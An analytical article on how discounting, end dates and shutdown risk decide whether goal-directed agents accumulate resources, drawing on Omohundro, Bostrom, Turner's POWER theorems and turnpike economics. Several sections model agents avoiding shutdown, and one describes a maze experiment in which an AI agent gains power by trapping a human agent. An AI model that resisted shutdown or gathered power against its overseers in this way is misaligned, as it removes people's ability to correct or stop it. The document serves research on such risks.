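# Time horizon and discounting as conditions for goal-neutral resource accumulation

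## Patience, horizons and the case for accumulating resources

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. For example, people who hope to restore a chapel, win an election or retire early can all use more money. Writers on AI safety apply the thesis to artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome. They infer that a very capable one would gather resources and resist shutdown almost regardless of the goal its designers gave it.

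Gathering resources usually means giving something up now for a later benefit, so the case for it holds only for an agent that gives later outcomes enough weight to justify the wait. The same trade-off governs household saving and economic growth. It matters for AI partly because a system working for people who want results soon may accumulate resources more slowly than a system without such people to satisfy.

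### The convergence claim and its time condition

In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

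Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, reasoned that a system will prefer to acquire resources quickly because it can then use them for longer, and because arriving early can keep others from taking them. An efficiency improvement has to be made only once but benefits the system for its whole lifetime. In the lecture, a system that improves its algorithms "is going to have better performance forever".

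A one-time sacrifice for lifelong benefits is worthwhile only to an agent that values the later benefits. Omohundro's main example, a chess robot that values winning as many games as possible against good players, meets this condition by construction, because a win in fifty years counts as much as a win tonight. A robot that valued only tonight's game might still seize a nearby processor to help it win, but it would have no reason to explore space, which Omohundro expects of resource-seeking systems in general.

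Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its standard form. Attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to realize its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's categories are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. The time condition is easier to find here than in Omohundro. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a "final goal that extends some way into the future". A footnote lists reasons why a singleton, an agent powerful enough to set global policy unopposed, might leave a technology undeveloped, including "a very high discount rate that strongly discourages investment".

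In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation combines. The first is that certain things would help many agents reach their goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. The usual argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

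Thorstad's point concerns agents with several goals, but even an agent with one goal and no scruples may leave a useful resource alone if it is too impatient to wait for the benefit. Convergence also has limits unrelated to time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so convergence often doesn't determine what an agent will do. Convergence is more likely to be predictive where an agent has the chance of near-absolute power.

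### Measuring patience

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the standard measure of how much the future counts is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward r that arrives t time steps from now counts as γ^t × r. An optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that earns the most discounted reward in a given environment. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), whose theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* treat γ as a variable, note that at γ = 0 optimal policies maximize only the reward of the next state.

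The discount factor γ sets what Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, call an effective horizon, and the agent neglects rewards far beyond it. The horizon is usually given as 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, so at γ = 0.9 about 35 percent of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step, and about 4 percent beyond the thirtieth.

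How far ahead an agent with a given discount factor looks depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.99, an agent looks ahead less than two minutes if a step lasts a second, and about three months if it lasts a day. Economists avoid this dependence by using a discount rate ρ, the yearly rate at which an agent marks down future benefits. A benefit t years away then has weight e^(−ρt), and a patient agent has a low ρ. If a step lasts Δ years, γ = e^(−ρΔ).

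A finite horizon is a fixed end date after which nothing counts for the agent. In AI capability measurements, "time horizon" instead means the length of task that a system can complete.

### When waiting pays

Suppose an agent holds one unit of a resource. It can use the unit now for one unit of reward, or reinvest it and hold 1+g units a step later, where g is growth per step. Reinvesting is better when γ(1+g) exceeds 1, where γ is the discount factor per step.

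If one unit of a resource doubles in ten steps, waiting yields two units, each with weight γ^10. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if 2γ^10 exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.933. If the resource doubles in a single step, any γ above 0.5 is enough. An agent with γ = 0.9 would let the one-step resource grow but use up the ten-step resource immediately, because two units ten steps away are worth only about 0.70 units now.

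| Time to double | Growth per step | Break-even γ | Effective horizon at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100% | 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 10 steps | 7.2% | 0.933 | 15 steps |
| 100 steps | 0.7% | 0.993 | 145 steps |

For all but the fastest-growing resources, the effective horizon therefore has to be at least roughly one and a half times the doubling time. In continuous time, the condition is r > ρ, where r is the yearly rate of return on reinvested resources and ρ is the discount rate. Someone who discounts at 3 percent a year gains by reinvesting at 5 percent and loses by reinvesting at 2 percent. Whether an agent is patient enough to accumulate resources therefore depends on the return available as well as on γ or ρ.

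Technology that raises the return on investment, or reduces what an agent must give up to get more resources, gives less patient agents a reason to accumulate. In Bostrom's extreme case, self-reproducing space probes exist and a single successful probe is enough to obtain a large part of the observable universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources added little. Bostrom adds that agents without such technology may often find that investing present resources to get more is not worthwhile. Patience hardly matters when an agent gives up nothing to gather resources. For example, Bostrom's agent with the single goal of making 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to recheck the count.

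Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent that discounts exponentially need not reach a point where further expansion stops being worthwhile. The speed of light limits the agent to polynomial growth in its resources, and discounting shrinks the value of later gains much faster than that. But the present value of the resources needed to launch a later probe shrinks by the same factor, up to a constant, as the present value of what the probe will bring back.

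If a probe uses resources c and brings in R after a lag of d years, launching it is worthwhile when e^(−ρd) × R exceeds c, where ρ is the annual discount rate. This condition depends on the lag but not on how long the expansion has been running. At a discount rate of 0.01 percent a year, a ten-year crossing to a neighbouring star reduces the value of the return by about 0.1 percent. A million-year crossing to another galaxy divides it by e^100, or about 10^43. An agent with that discount rate may therefore have good reason to expand throughout its own galaxy but no reason to leave it.

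The break-even condition assumes that twice the resources are twice as valuable. Economists usually model savers as if the value of extra resources levels off, in which case an agent that expects to be richer later needs a higher return before it gives anything up today. The condition also assumes that g is constant. If γ(1+g) stayed above 1 forever, waiting one more step would always be better than spending, and the agent would never use anything. In any real case, growth slows down or an end date arrives.

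### Shutdown risk as a form of discounting

An agent may also give little weight to the future because it may be shut down before then. Suppose it faces a constant chance h of shutdown at each step and collects nothing afterwards. Its chance of still running after t steps is (1−h)^t, so a reward r due at step t is worth γ^t × (1−h)^t × r = [γ(1−h)]^t × r. The agent therefore ranks its plans exactly as an agent with no shutdown risk and a discount factor of γ(1−h) would. With γ = 0.99 and a 5 percent risk per step, γ(1−h) is 0.9405, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17.

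Fedus and colleagues, building on a 1998 result by Sozou, interpret the whole of γ as the probability per step that the agent continues. A known constant hazard rate λ then corresponds to γ = e^(−λ).

Risk and impatience are no longer interchangeable once the agent can reduce the risk. An agent that earns one unit per step, with γ = 0.99 and a 5 percent risk of shutdown at each step (h = 0.05), has an expected discounted income of about 17 units. Without the risk it would be 100, so the agent would gain from removing the risk even if that meant giving up as much as 83 percent of its income at every step. An agent that faces no shutdown risk but is less patient, with γ = 0.9405, also values its income at about 17 units, but it has no risk to remove. In this example, more patient agents gain more from protecting themselves. Removing the same 5 percent risk is worth 31 percent of income to an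 agent with γ = 0.9, and less than 5 percent to one with γ = 0.5.

The condition for accumulating becomes γ(1−h)(1+g) > 1, where γ is the discount factor, h is the risk of shutdown at each step and g is the resource's growth rate per step. An agent with γ = 0.99 and a resource that doubles in ten steps should reinvest as long as the risk of shutdown is below about 5.8 percent a step. Above that, it does better to spend at once unless it can reduce the risk. Resources may help it do so, since Bostrom counts backup systems and perimeter defences among their uses. A threat of shutdown can therefore discourage saving for later while giving the agent a new reason to acquire resources now.

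All this assumes that shutdown ends the rewards. Omohundro expects systems to copy themselves or create proxy agents that promote the same goals. If an agent's goal concerns the state of the world, and copies or proxies would keep pursuing it after the agent shuts down, then the shutdown sets the goal back much less, and h is a poor guide to how far ahead the agent plans.

Fedus and colleagues show, following Sozou, that if an agent faces a constant but unknown hazard rate and holds an exponential prior over it with mean k, its expected chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1+kt). This function falls steeply at first and then flattens. It describes hyperbolic discounting, which many experiments have found in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a more general version from a gamma distribution over the hazard rate.

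Uncertainty about the hazard rate can reverse a decision to accumulate. An agent with no impatience of its own might hold one unit of a resource that doubles every ten steps. If it knows the hazard rate is 0.1 per step, waiting twenty steps quadruples the resource but leaves a 0.135 chance of survival, for an expected 0.54 units, so spending now is better. If 0.1 is only the mean of an exponential prior over the hazard rate, the chance of surviving twenty steps is one in three, and the expected result is 1.33 units, so waiting is better. The chance of surviving a long wait is higher under this prior because the hazard rate may be low, and an agent that does survive was probably in a safe environment all along.

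### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People may call a system short-sighted because of heavy discounting, a fixed end date or myopic training, but these affect accumulation differently.

An agent that discounts heavily (one with a low γ) judges the same investment the same way at every date, and it will still reinvest if the return is high enough. An agent with a fixed end date may not discount at all before then, but no return makes an investment worthwhile to it if the investment matures after the end. With fifty steps left, it will accept an investment that matures in ten steps, but with nine left it will refuse the same one. Such an agent can look like a committed saver for most of its existence.

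Myopic training reinforces each action only according to its immediate reward. Unlike heavy discounting or an end date, which describe what an agent wants, the term describes how a system came to behave as it does. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting system ignores later outcomes.

The word "short-term" is similarly ambiguous. In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, riceissa listed six ways in which a preference can be short or long, including how far ahead it looks, whether it concerns the next action or an open-ended goal, and how much reflection lies behind it. Christiano replied that "short" covered how far ahead a preference looks and whether it concerns the next action. Yet his example of a short-term preference, earlier in the exchange, was that the AI should "acquire flexible influence that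 I can use to get what I want". Even someone who is quite impatient can have that preference today, and an AI that satisfied it would accumulate resources.

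## How the power-seeking theorems depend on the discount factor

The condition γ(1+g) > 1 determines whether an agent with a known goal should wait for one investment to grow. Power-seeking theorems cover agents whose goals are unknown, and concern how many of an agent's possible goals would make the same step optimal. The best known are by Turner and colleagues, whose paper has several versions. In the June 2020 version, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, the amount of convergence on the same step depends on γ. The 2021 version contains theorems that hold at every γ, but they apply only where keeping options open takes the agent no extra time.

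### States, options and POWER

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and together these determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends there. Turner and colleagues work with a finite number of states and an agent that runs forever. They represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave. The agent keeps receiving the terminal state's reward at every later step, so shutdown is the best outcome for some reward functions.

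Write V*_R(s, γ) for the discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s under reward function R. Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging this value over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor (1−γ)/γ keeps the discounted sum from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The weights on later steps, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by the inverse turns the sum into a weighted average reward per step. Near γ = 0, POWER is the average of the best reward available on the next step. Near γ = 1, it is the average of the best reward rate the agent can sustain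 in the long run.

The 2021 version has a worked example in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, the mean of one draw. An agent that can move between two states and stay in either has 2/3, the mean of the higher of two draws. In a third position, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but must return immediately. It averages 2/3 on the next step and 1/2 on the step after that, because by then it is in the first state again. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12, about 0.58, at γ = 1. This position therefore has the same POWER as the one where the agent can stay in either state when γ = 0, and less when γ is higher.

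### The 2020 version and the threshold at γ = 2/3

An optimal agent with γ = 0 goes to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. If rewards are independent draws from one distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to be that state, regardless of how many further states it leads to. Turner and colleagues prove in the 2020 version that instrumental convergence does not exist at γ = 0.

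Their second figure shows convergence switching on as γ rises. Rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1. One position opens at once onto two options, and the other opens onto three, but only after a delay of one step. Suppose that each option is a terminal state. The agent in the first position takes the better of the two and keeps it forever, so its POWER is the mean of the higher of two draws:

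POWER(two now) = 2/3

The agent in the second position spends one step in an in-between state, with mean reward 1/2, and then keeps the best of three, with mean 3/4. In the weighted average the first step has weight 1−γ and all the later steps together have weight γ:

POWER(three later) = (1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

The second position, with three distant options, has more POWER than the first, with two nearby options, when 1/2 + γ/4 > 2/3, or γ > 2/3. The first position therefore has more POWER at γ = 0.5, and the second has more at γ = 0.9.

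By the same algebra, if the three options lie behind k in-between states, the condition becomes γ^k > 2/3. The threshold for γ is 0.960 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.996 for 100 steps, so the effective horizon has to be about two and a half times the delay. Adding more distant options has a limited effect because, with uniform rewards, the best option's reward is at most 1 however many there are. The distant position therefore has more POWER only if γ^k > 1/3. An agent with γ below about 0.896 has more POWER with two adjacent options than with any number of options ten steps away.

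POWER averages value over reward functions, so one position can have higher POWER than another even when most reward functions favour the other. Suppose one junction leads directly to the two terminal states and also to the in-between state with three behind it. At γ = 2/3 the two branches have equal average value, but the longer branch is optimal for only 47 percent of reward functions. That share reaches half at a γ of about 0.75. Turner and colleagues give an example in the 2021 version in which the mismatch persists even at γ = 1. An action that leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, against 2/3 for the alternative, is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

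The 2020 version also proves that as γ approaches 1, optimal policies tend to steer towards the parts of the environment with more terminal states. In the limit, only the reward of the terminal state where the agent ends up matters. If an agent can reach eleven terminal states, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards are independent draws, each state is equally likely to be the best. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for 10/11, or about 91 percent, of reward functions.

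How near γ has to be to 1 for this depends on the distance to the other ten. Suppose shutdown is one step away, and the other ten terminal states lie behind a corridor of n states that the agent has to walk through without stopping. Shutdown pays a uniform reward U forever. The corridor route pays a weighted average of (1−γ^n) × (the average reward along the corridor) + γ^n × (the best of ten draws). Because U is uniform, the probability that it falls below a given value equals that value. The share of reward functions that favour the corridor is therefore the mean of the corridor route:

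share avoiding shutdown = (1−γ^n) × 1/2 + γ^n × 10/11

| γ | Corridor of 1 state | 10 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 87% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 91% | 87% |
| limit at 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

For at most half of reward functions, therefore, an agent with γ = 0.9 avoids shutdown for the sake of ten better places a hundred steps away. In the same environment and with the same set of possible goals, an agent with γ = 0.999 does so for 87 percent of reward functions.

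### Why some theorems hold at every γ

The 2021 version no longer relies on independent random rewards. Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of reward functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as violate it. They define "most" the same way for distributions over reward functions.

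Proposition 6.6 compares two positions, A and B. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every route worth taking from B into a route from A, then A has at least as much POWER as B for most distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1. Proposition 6.9 extends this to actions. The action with more options tends to lead to more POWER if the agent cannot return to its starting point after taking the other one. It also tends to be optimal if the agent can reach the states behind each action only by taking that action.

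These results hold for every γ because matching routes must reach corresponding states on the same steps. Turner and colleagues describe a route by its discounted visits to each state, written as a function of γ, which fixes the timing of each visit. A therefore offers everything B offers, at the same time, and perhaps more. The agent never has to wait for the larger set of options, so its patience doesn't matter. In the 2020 example, the second position has three options against two, but all three become available one step later, so neither proposition applies.

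The claim for all γ is also weak, since "at least as many" allows a tie. Turner and colleagues rule out a tie under conditions that cover γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, an agent that compares two neighbouring states by their immediate reward can still be evenly split between them, which is consistent with the 2020 result.

Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that these propositions require as hard to satisfy. In their example, an agent is in a room with a vase, and breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the agent's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it. Leaving the vase alone takes no time, but an agent that builds a factory must give up the use of the materials for a while before the factory gives it more options than it has now. The theorems that hold at every γ don't cover this kind of accumulation.

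### Results for γ = 1

The broader theorems do not require timing to match. They concern agents that maximize average reward over an infinite run, which corresponds to γ = 1, so only long-run behaviour matters. Turner and colleagues describe that behaviour with recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run fraction of steps the agent spends in each state. In the simplest case the agent stays in one state forever, but it can also cycle among several.

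A position from which the agent can reach more recurrent state distributions tends to have more POWER at γ = 1, again after relabelling, however long it takes to reach them (proposition 6.12). Agents that maximize average reward tend to end up in larger sets of such distributions (theorem 6.13) and tend not to end up in any given resting state (corollary 6.14). The shutdown state is a resting state because an agent cannot leave it, so these agents tend not to enter it. In Pac-Man, an agent about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of resting patterns if it turns away, but only the "game over" screen if it goes on. It therefore turns away under most reward functions, including functions quite unlike the game's own score.

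These results come closer to the informal argument for gathering resources, because they allow the agent to take a detour to a position with more options. At γ = 1 the agent maximizes average reward, and rewards over any finite period don't affect that average, so the length of the detour doesn't matter. The agent would accept a thousand years of low reward to reach a slightly better permanent state. This is why the bottom row of the table above is the same for every corridor.

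Some of this also applies to real agents with γ below 1, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with γ from 0 to 1. If an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does at every γ sufficiently close to 1. The result gives no general bound on how close γ has to be. In the example with three delayed options, γ = 0.7 is close enough if the delay is one step, but γ = 0.99 is not if the delay is a hundred steps.

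Continuity of POWER also leaves open whether agents would choose the action. The theorems about where optimal agents end up concern γ = 1, and Turner and colleagues leave the link to optimal behaviour at γ ≈ 1 to future work. For any single reward function, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be differs between reward functions. If a reward function makes a distant state only very slightly better than a nearby one, going to the distant state is optimal only when γ is extremely close to 1.

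Resource accumulation appears in the paper only as a conjecture. "Extrapolating from our results", Turner and colleagues expect that when γ ≈ 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this step. The theorems also don't model other agents, and Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Because the conjecture is limited to γ ≈ 1, an agent that discounts heavily relative to the time accumulation takes would not be a counterexample.

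The paper mentions turnpike theory, a related body of work in economics that studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

### POWER in mazes

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER on grids where an agent moves between neighbouring cells or stays put, with independent uniform rewards. In a maze of 31 cells, an agent with γ = 0.01 has the most POWER at junctions, which all have about equal POWER, and the least at dead ends. At γ = 0.99, POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze, because junctions with the same number of exits can differ in their distance from other cells. From one such junction, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner, while from another, no cell is more than seven steps away. On an irregular grid of 220 cells, POWER also shifts from many local peaks to a few central ones as γ increases.

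Harris suggests that if instrumental value becomes concentrated in fewer places as agents become more far-sighted, several such agents might compete for those places. They may have little to gain by competing in these mazes, though. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1−γ, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01. Harris's animation scales its colours to the highest and lowest values at each γ, so it shows where the best cells are but not how much better they are. For very patient agents, POWER can differ greatly between adjacent states only when the agent cannot quickly undo the move between them, as when it enters the shutdown state.

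Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put a second agent into the same maze. One agent stands for a human and learns an optimal policy for each sampled reward function. The experimenters then freeze that policy and train the other agent, which stands for a powerful AI, against it. Although the two agents' rewards are independent, positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less. In this version of the maze, the conflict is weaker between patient agents. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across states is about −0.54 when both have γ = 0.1 and about −0.32 when both have γ = 0.99.

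The agents in those runs could occupy the same cell. When Harris and simonsdsuo forbade this, the correlation became about −0.45 at both discount factors. The rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents because both lost options when they stood next to each other, so both had reason to keep apart. It increased conflict between far-sighted agents because the AI agent could now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The AI agent's POWER was highest when it was two steps away from being able to do this. The blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

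The paper presents these results as existence proofs from anecdotal examples. It reports that the behavior appeared above γ = 0.9 as the discount factor was varied, but does not measure this systematically. Both agents had the same γ in every reported run, so the experiments do not cover a patient AI facing an impatient human. They show one way of gaining power over another agent that is worthwhile only to an agent that looks far enough ahead, and the threshold depends on the layout of the maze.

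In a reply to a reader, Harris suggests that a very capable agent with a single goal might first gather POWER, passing through states that are useful for many goals, and then use it up in pursuing its own. Paperclip and thumbtack maximizers would behave alike in the first phase and differently in the second, and both would end with zero POWER. Harris calls this account hypothetical and proposes to test it by plotting POWER along an agent's path. The first phase is a detour like the corridor above, so an agent that discounts heavily would shorten or skip it.

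### How the spread of goals changes the threshold

The value 2/3 in the 2020 example comes from uniform rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo note that rewards in the real world are sparser and often follow power laws, and recommend experiments with other distributions. The algebra gives some idea of the effect. Suppose that each state pays either 1 or nothing, and that a state pays nothing with probability q. The chance that at least one of two options pays is 1−q², and for three options it is 1−q³. The three delayed options then have more POWER than the two immediate ones when

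γ > 1/(1+q)

The threshold discount factor is about 0.53 if 90 percent of states are worthless to the agent, and about 0.91 if only 10 percent are. An agent that few outcomes would satisfy gains a lot from one more option and needs little patience to wait for it, while an agent that most outcomes would satisfy probably already has a good one nearby. The patience needed for accumulation therefore depends on how demanding the agent's goals are, even when the environment and the delay stay the same.

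Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that a real agent maximizes its own values, not shuffled versions of them, so a count of shuffled reward functions is weak evidence about what that agent will do. The count is no evidence about which discount factor an agent is likely to have, because Turner and colleagues hold γ fixed while they shuffle rewards. Designers set a discount factor when they train a reinforcement learning agent, but the trained system might behave as if it had a different one. To apply the theorems, one needs to know both the effective γ and how long the relevant options take to arrive.

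Thorstad's paper also gives a reason not to rely on the number of options alone. If every state in a large connected network is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep, a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. In the 2020 example, three delayed options with identical rewards are worth as much as one. Their POWER is 1/2, while that of the two immediate options is 2/3, so no γ below 1 makes them worth waiting for on average. A higher γ can make waiting worthwhile on average only if the later options differ in how well they serve the agent's goal.

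### Power without a discount factor

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces discounted rewards with a utility for each final outcome. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, a branching sequence of choices and chance events, and maximizes expected utility without discounting outcomes that arrive later. Tarsney presents this as more general than the reinforcement learning theorems because it doesn't assume that goals take the form of discounted sums. However, the model has no variable for the agent's patience.

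An impatient agent can still fit Tarsney's framework if the description of an outcome includes its date. Whether his results then apply depends on the definition of power. On the simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other does, and more. Every agent weakly prefers the more powerful position in this sense. A stricter definition also requires the weaker position's lotteries to lie in the interior of the stronger position's set. Any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes can then improve on each of those lotteries, so it strictly prefers the stronger position. Neither result depends on patience, because the agent keeps every lottery it would have had in the weaker position.

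Saving a resource meets neither condition, because the agent gives up the outcome in which it uses the resource today. To compare such cases, Tarsney introduces a looser definition that, like the propositions of Turner and colleagues, allows outcomes to swap places. It relies on a random utility function that is symmetric, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any reshuffling of it. When outcomes are dated, late outcomes are therefore as likely to be valued highly as early ones.

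An agent with one unit of a resource that doubles every ten steps can spend it now, or keep it and choose later between two units at step ten and four at step twenty. Saving leads to two of the three possible outcomes, so an agent with a randomly generated utility function saves with probability 2/3. An agent that values units in proportion to their number and has γ = 0.9 spends at once, because for this agent saving is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.933. The 2/3 result depends on the symmetry assumption, under which agents as a group have no preference for earlier outcomes.

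Tarsney's strongest claim, that nearly absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximizers, needs a similar qualification. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that gains it after a century of accumulation can choose any outcome from then on, but it can't choose to have been well off during that century. If the agent discounts steeply, it cares most about what it gave up along the way, so near-absolute power is tempting only if the agent can get it quickly.

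## Planners with an end date: the turnpike theorem

Harris's suggestion that a capable agent might gather widely useful resources first and turn to its own goal later has an older counterpart in economics. In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described the same pattern for whole economies. Their planner wants as much as possible of a particular mix of goods on a fixed future date. If that date is far enough away, the planner spends most of the time on whichever mix grows fastest, regardless of the final mix it wants, and switches to the final mix late.

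They worked with John von Neumann's model of an expanding economy, in which each process turns input goods at the start of a period into output goods at the end. Workers' consumption counts as an input, like fuel, and no fixed supply of land or minerals limits growth. Some set of proportions, the fastest-growing mix, lets every stock grow together at the highest possible rate.

*Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reprints the passage that gave the theorem its name. In it, Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow compared the fastest-growing mix to a turnpike, or toll motorway, with a network of minor roads beside it. A driver on a short trip may do best to stay on the minor roads. If the start and destination are far enough apart, "it will always pay to get on to ...", even though this adds some distance at either end.

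The planner in this theorem is extremely patient up to the end date, because it values nothing that happens earlier. Discounting doesn't change its choice, because every plan pays off on the same day and a discount factor shrinks all the payoffs in the same proportion. Its choice does depend on how far away the end date is.

### A detour that takes ten years to pay

Suppose two planners each start with 100 units of materials. One wants ships and the other wants cathedrals. Either can turn the materials into its own goods straight away without loss, and those goods then grow at 5 percent a year. The fastest-growing mix, perhaps of machine tools and power stations, grows at 10 percent, but converting into it loses 20 percent and converting out of it loses another 20 percent. A planner that takes the detour therefore keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of what it would have had without conversion losses.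 After T years the detour gives more if

0.64 × 1.10^T > 1.05^T, or (1.10/1.05)^T > 1/0.64

which holds once T exceeds about 9.6 years.

| Years to the end date | Final goods, direct route | Final goods, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 | 103 |
| 10 | 163 | 166 |
| 20 | 265 | 431 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 7,513 |

With five years to go, one planner builds ships and the other builds cathedrals from the first day. The two behave identically until the last day if they have twenty years, so an observer who saw only the first nineteen could not tell which planner wanted ships and which wanted cathedrals.

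The threshold depends on the conversion losses and the gap between the growth rates. It drops to about two years if each conversion loses 5 percent, and rises to about thirty if each loses half. If the fastest mix grows at 6 percent instead of 10, the threshold rises to 47 years. Some goals rule out a late switch. A planner that wants two-hundred-year-old oaks has to plant them two hundred years before the end, so it leaves the common path much earlier than one that wants ships.

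Impatience matters again if the planner can use its goods at any time up to the end date. By the break-even condition, a planner that discounts at less than 5 percent a year would wait until the end date even on the direct route, so its threshold for the detour is still 9.6 years. One that discounts at 7 percent would rather use its goods now than let them grow at 5 percent, so the detour has to beat immediate use, which takes about 16 years. The threshold rises to 49 years at 9 percent, and at 10 percent or more the detour is not worthwhile for any end date.

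### Why the time off the turnpike is limited

The theorem covers economies with many goods and gradual conversion, where a planner can't simply compare two routes. The 1958 proof was not quite complete and dealt with two sectors and paths that start near the turnpike. In 1961 Roy Radner proved a version for paths from any starting point, and his argument also works for the ships and cathedrals.

A plan that spends τ years off the fastest-growing mix loses about 4.5 percent (a factor of 1.05/1.10) in each of those years, so it ends with at most 100 × 1.10^T × (1.05/1.10)^τ units. The detour ends with 64 × 1.10^T. An optimal plan must do at least as well as the detour, so τ can't be more than 9.6 years. This limit is the same for a twenty-year plan and a two-thousand-year plan, but in the longer plan it is less than half a percent of the time. Radner's proof measures the yearly loss at prices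 that make the fastest-growing mix just break even, a technique economists call the value-loss method.

Trélat and Zuazua prove a sharper result in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system at least cost. Their basic case has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and fixed starting and final states. At time t, the distance between the optimal path and the cheapest steady state is at most a constant times

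e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where T is the end date and ν is a positive number that doesn't depend on T. If ν is 0.5 a year, this sum is about 0.013 halfway through a twenty-year plan and below 0.0001 halfway through a forty-year plan. The constant grows with the distance of the start and finish from the steady state. A planner can get close to the optimum by moving quickly to the steady state, staying there, and leaving just in time to reach the required final state.

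### Planners who consume along the way

Most planners care about what happens before the end date. Economists model a planner that chooses how much to consume and invest each period to maximize the total utility of consumption over time. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* works through the case where the planner must also leave a given stock of capital at the end. Ending with more than the required stock is wasteful, since the planner could have consumed the difference. When time is short, the planner moves almost directly to the required stock. The longer the horizon, the closer its path comes to the one a planner with no end date would follow. If no capital has to remain, the planner builds up capital and then consumes all of it by the end date.

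Khan and Piazza (2018), in *Turnpike Theory, a Current Perspective*, separate turnpike results for plans with an end date, which go back to an idea Samuelson had in 1949, from the later claim that plans without an end date converge to a long-run path. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) similarly separates undiscounted problems with an end date from discounted problems without one. This matters here because discounting can undermine only the results for plans without an end date.

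Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1965 that, in a one-good economy with discounting, the planner's capital converges to the level at which one more unit yields a return equal to the population growth rate plus the discount rate. The shape of the utility function affects how fast capital reaches that level but not the level itself. If population is constant, capital does not wear out, and output is proportional to the cube root of capital, a planner that discounts at 2 percent a year ends up with about four times as much capital as one that discounts at 5 percent, whatever either of them wants the consumption for.

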